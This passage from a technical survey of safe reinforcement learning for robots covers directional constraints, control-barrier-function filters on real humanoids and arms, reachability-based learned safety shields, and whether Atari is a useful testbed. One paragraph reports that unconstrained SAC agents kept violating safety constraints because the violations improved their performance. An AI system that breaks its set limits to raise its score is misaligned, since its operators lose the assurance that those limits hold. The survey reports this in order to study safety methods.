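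With $\beta = 1$, a robot 3 units from the wall moves at 99.9% of its commanded velocity. At 1 unit it moves at 86%, and at 0.1 units at about 10%, so it slows down as it approaches and never reaches the wall. With several constraints, the same calculation shrinks only the part of a movement that changes the distance to a limit, so the robot can still move freely along the limit.

The formula also slows a robot that is trying to move away from the wall. Magliano, Liu and colleagues fixed this in *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (July 2026). Their version first calculates whether an action would bring the robot closer to each limit, and ignores the limits the robot would move away from. At 0.1 units from the wall, a command to move away is now left almost unchanged.

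Directional constraints were tested on three simulated tasks. In the first, a seven-joint KUKA arm plays air hockey without leaving the table area or exceeding its joint limits. The second is a two-dimensional version with a three-joint arm. In the third, a drone follows a moving target around a column. Each experiment was run 15 times using SAC, an algorithm for continuous actions that trains a separate network to choose them.

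Magliano and colleagues compared the method with unconstrained SAC on flat air hockey and the drone task. On the drone task, and on the hockey task when the agent controlled acceleration, the unconstrained agent still violated constraints at the end of training, and the violations improved its performance. The constrained agent stayed safe throughout training, according to the paper, and reached a similar final performance. This is a harder test than those on Atari, because here breaking a rule helped the agent. The violations appear only as curves, so the difference is hard to quantify.

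Unconstrained SAC could not learn the KUKA arm task at all, so there was no such comparison for that arm. Directional constraints sped up learning compared with the original ATACOM and usually reduced violations, except early in training, when the agent moved more freely. The safety guarantee assumes a perfect model, but the equations left out the KUKA arm's motor torques and low-level controller, so faster shots may also have caused small violations. The original ATACOM has continued training policies on a real air-hockey robot, but Magliano and colleagues have not yet reported hardware results for their version.

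Hardware figures come from Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement*. They built a filter that can follow any trained policy. It uses control barrier functions, which are conditions that tighten as the robot nears a limit. For a joint with velocity $v$ and limit $v_{\max}$, the filter allows only accelerations

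$$a \le \lambda\,(v_{\max} - v)$$

With a velocity limit of 2 radians per second and $\lambda = 10$, a joint moving at 1.5 radians per second may accelerate at no more than 5 radians per second squared. The maximum falls to 1 at a velocity of 1.9 and to 0 at the limit. At every control step, the filter finds the command closest to the policy's own that satisfies all such conditions for position, velocity, torque and collisions.

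A policy trained under constraints broke its limits 10.04 times per second on a real H1 humanoid without the filter. Its training had ended episodes at random after violations, much as a DQN's training episodes can end when a life is lost. The filter cut the rate by 92%, to 0.80 per second, which is still 48 violations a minute. On a Kinova arm, it eliminated violations. It also eliminated them in simulation, where its equations match the robot exactly.

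Muraccioli and colleagues also calculate that if a joint's real acceleration differs from the model's prediction by at most $\delta$, its velocity can eventually exceed its limit by up to $\delta/\lambda$. In the example above, an error of 1 allows an excess of 0.1 radians per second. The guarantee also does not hold if no command satisfies every condition, a limitation shared by the bounded-prescience shield.

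Training with constraints in simulation and then moving to hardware can still work. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports whole-body movements on a G1 humanoid and collision-free flight between waypoints on a small drone, with no further training after simulation. Its method limits the probability of a collision in an episode, not the expected total cost. The two limits can differ sharply. The driver in the earlier example averages 0.5 crashes per race but has only a 1% chance of crashing in any given race, because all 50 crashes fall in one race out of a hundred.

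### Look-ahead shields on real arms

Equations are little help with hazards such as spilling, so some researchers have returned to learned models. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) trains a world model on camera images and examples that include failures, then uses it to predict what will happen. On a real Franka arm, the resulting filter kept the robot from spilling a bag's contents or knocking over objects, even when a person was controlling the arm.

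Reachability analysis, the theory behind this filter, asks how close the robot will come to failure if it does its best from now on. If $\ell(s)$ is the present safety margin, negative in a failure, the value of a state is

$$V(s) = \min\Big\{\ell(s),\; \max_{a} V(s')\Big\}$$

Suppose the best available path has margins of 5, 2, −1 and 4 cm. Its value is −1, the smallest margin, because later safety cannot make up for the failure. This calculation is designed to catch a substantial risk of failure that a critic estimating an average cost, such as the one in Goodall and Belardinelli's shield, can miss. However, a learned version of $V$ can also be wrong.

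*Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) describes two ways to use such values. A filter can switch abruptly to a fallback action when a violation is imminent, or it can adjust the policy's action gradually as the danger grows. The gradual version avoids sudden jerks, which matter much more for a hand holding an object than for a player using a joystick.

Replacing an emulator's labels takes considerable work. For *AnySafe* (2025), a real Franka arm swept objects across a table while keeping them out of an area that a person specified with a picture. The world model learned from 1,300 recorded sequences, 1,000 of them with random actions. The researchers also used 300 labelled sequences and 4,000 labelled images to set the filter's threshold. *EigenSafe* (2025) also combines simulation and hardware. Its method balanced safety and performance better than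 the alternatives in four simulated tasks, and its hardware task was to pour almonds into a pan without spilling or colliding.

These systems support the view that safety ideas can move from games to robots even if trained networks cannot. A learned look-ahead shield on Atari and a filter on a Franka arm have much the same parts: a model that predicts the future, a failure detector and a backup action. The network's weights and its violation rate in Seaquest would not apply to the arm, but an engineer could still learn from Atari that the critics need care. Q-learning moved to robots in the same way. QT-Opt kept DQN's stored experience, target networks and random actions, but replaced the short list of possible actions with a search.

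Dulac-Arnold and colleagues describe how researchers combined expert demonstrations with a DQN to play Atari games, and later with DDPG, an algorithm for continuous actions, to insert parts with a robot. They also report that adding safety layers to a network had let some agents learn without violations and some policies transfer to the real world. However, they accept a fallback controller only as a last resort and argue that a system should not explicitly rely on one.

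The similarity between the shields is weaker evidence for Atari's usefulness as a test than it seems. The Franka filters build on reachability analysis, which comes from control theory, so their designers could have arrived at them without any experiments on games. Atari may be an easy place to discard bad ideas, but if a similar idea works on a robot, that does not prove that testing it on Atari first was useful.

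A direct comparison would need the same safety method in both settings, and there appears to be no published example. Other researchers have trained physical robots with Dreamer, the family of world models that Goodall and Belardinelli used, but without their shield. The high-current reflex protects the motors of a robot that plays Atari, so it has no use in the emulator. The robot that Javed and colleagues built would suit such a comparison well because its games still run in ALE. The existing detectors could count violations exactly while a shield operated with a real camera and joystick and the delay between them.
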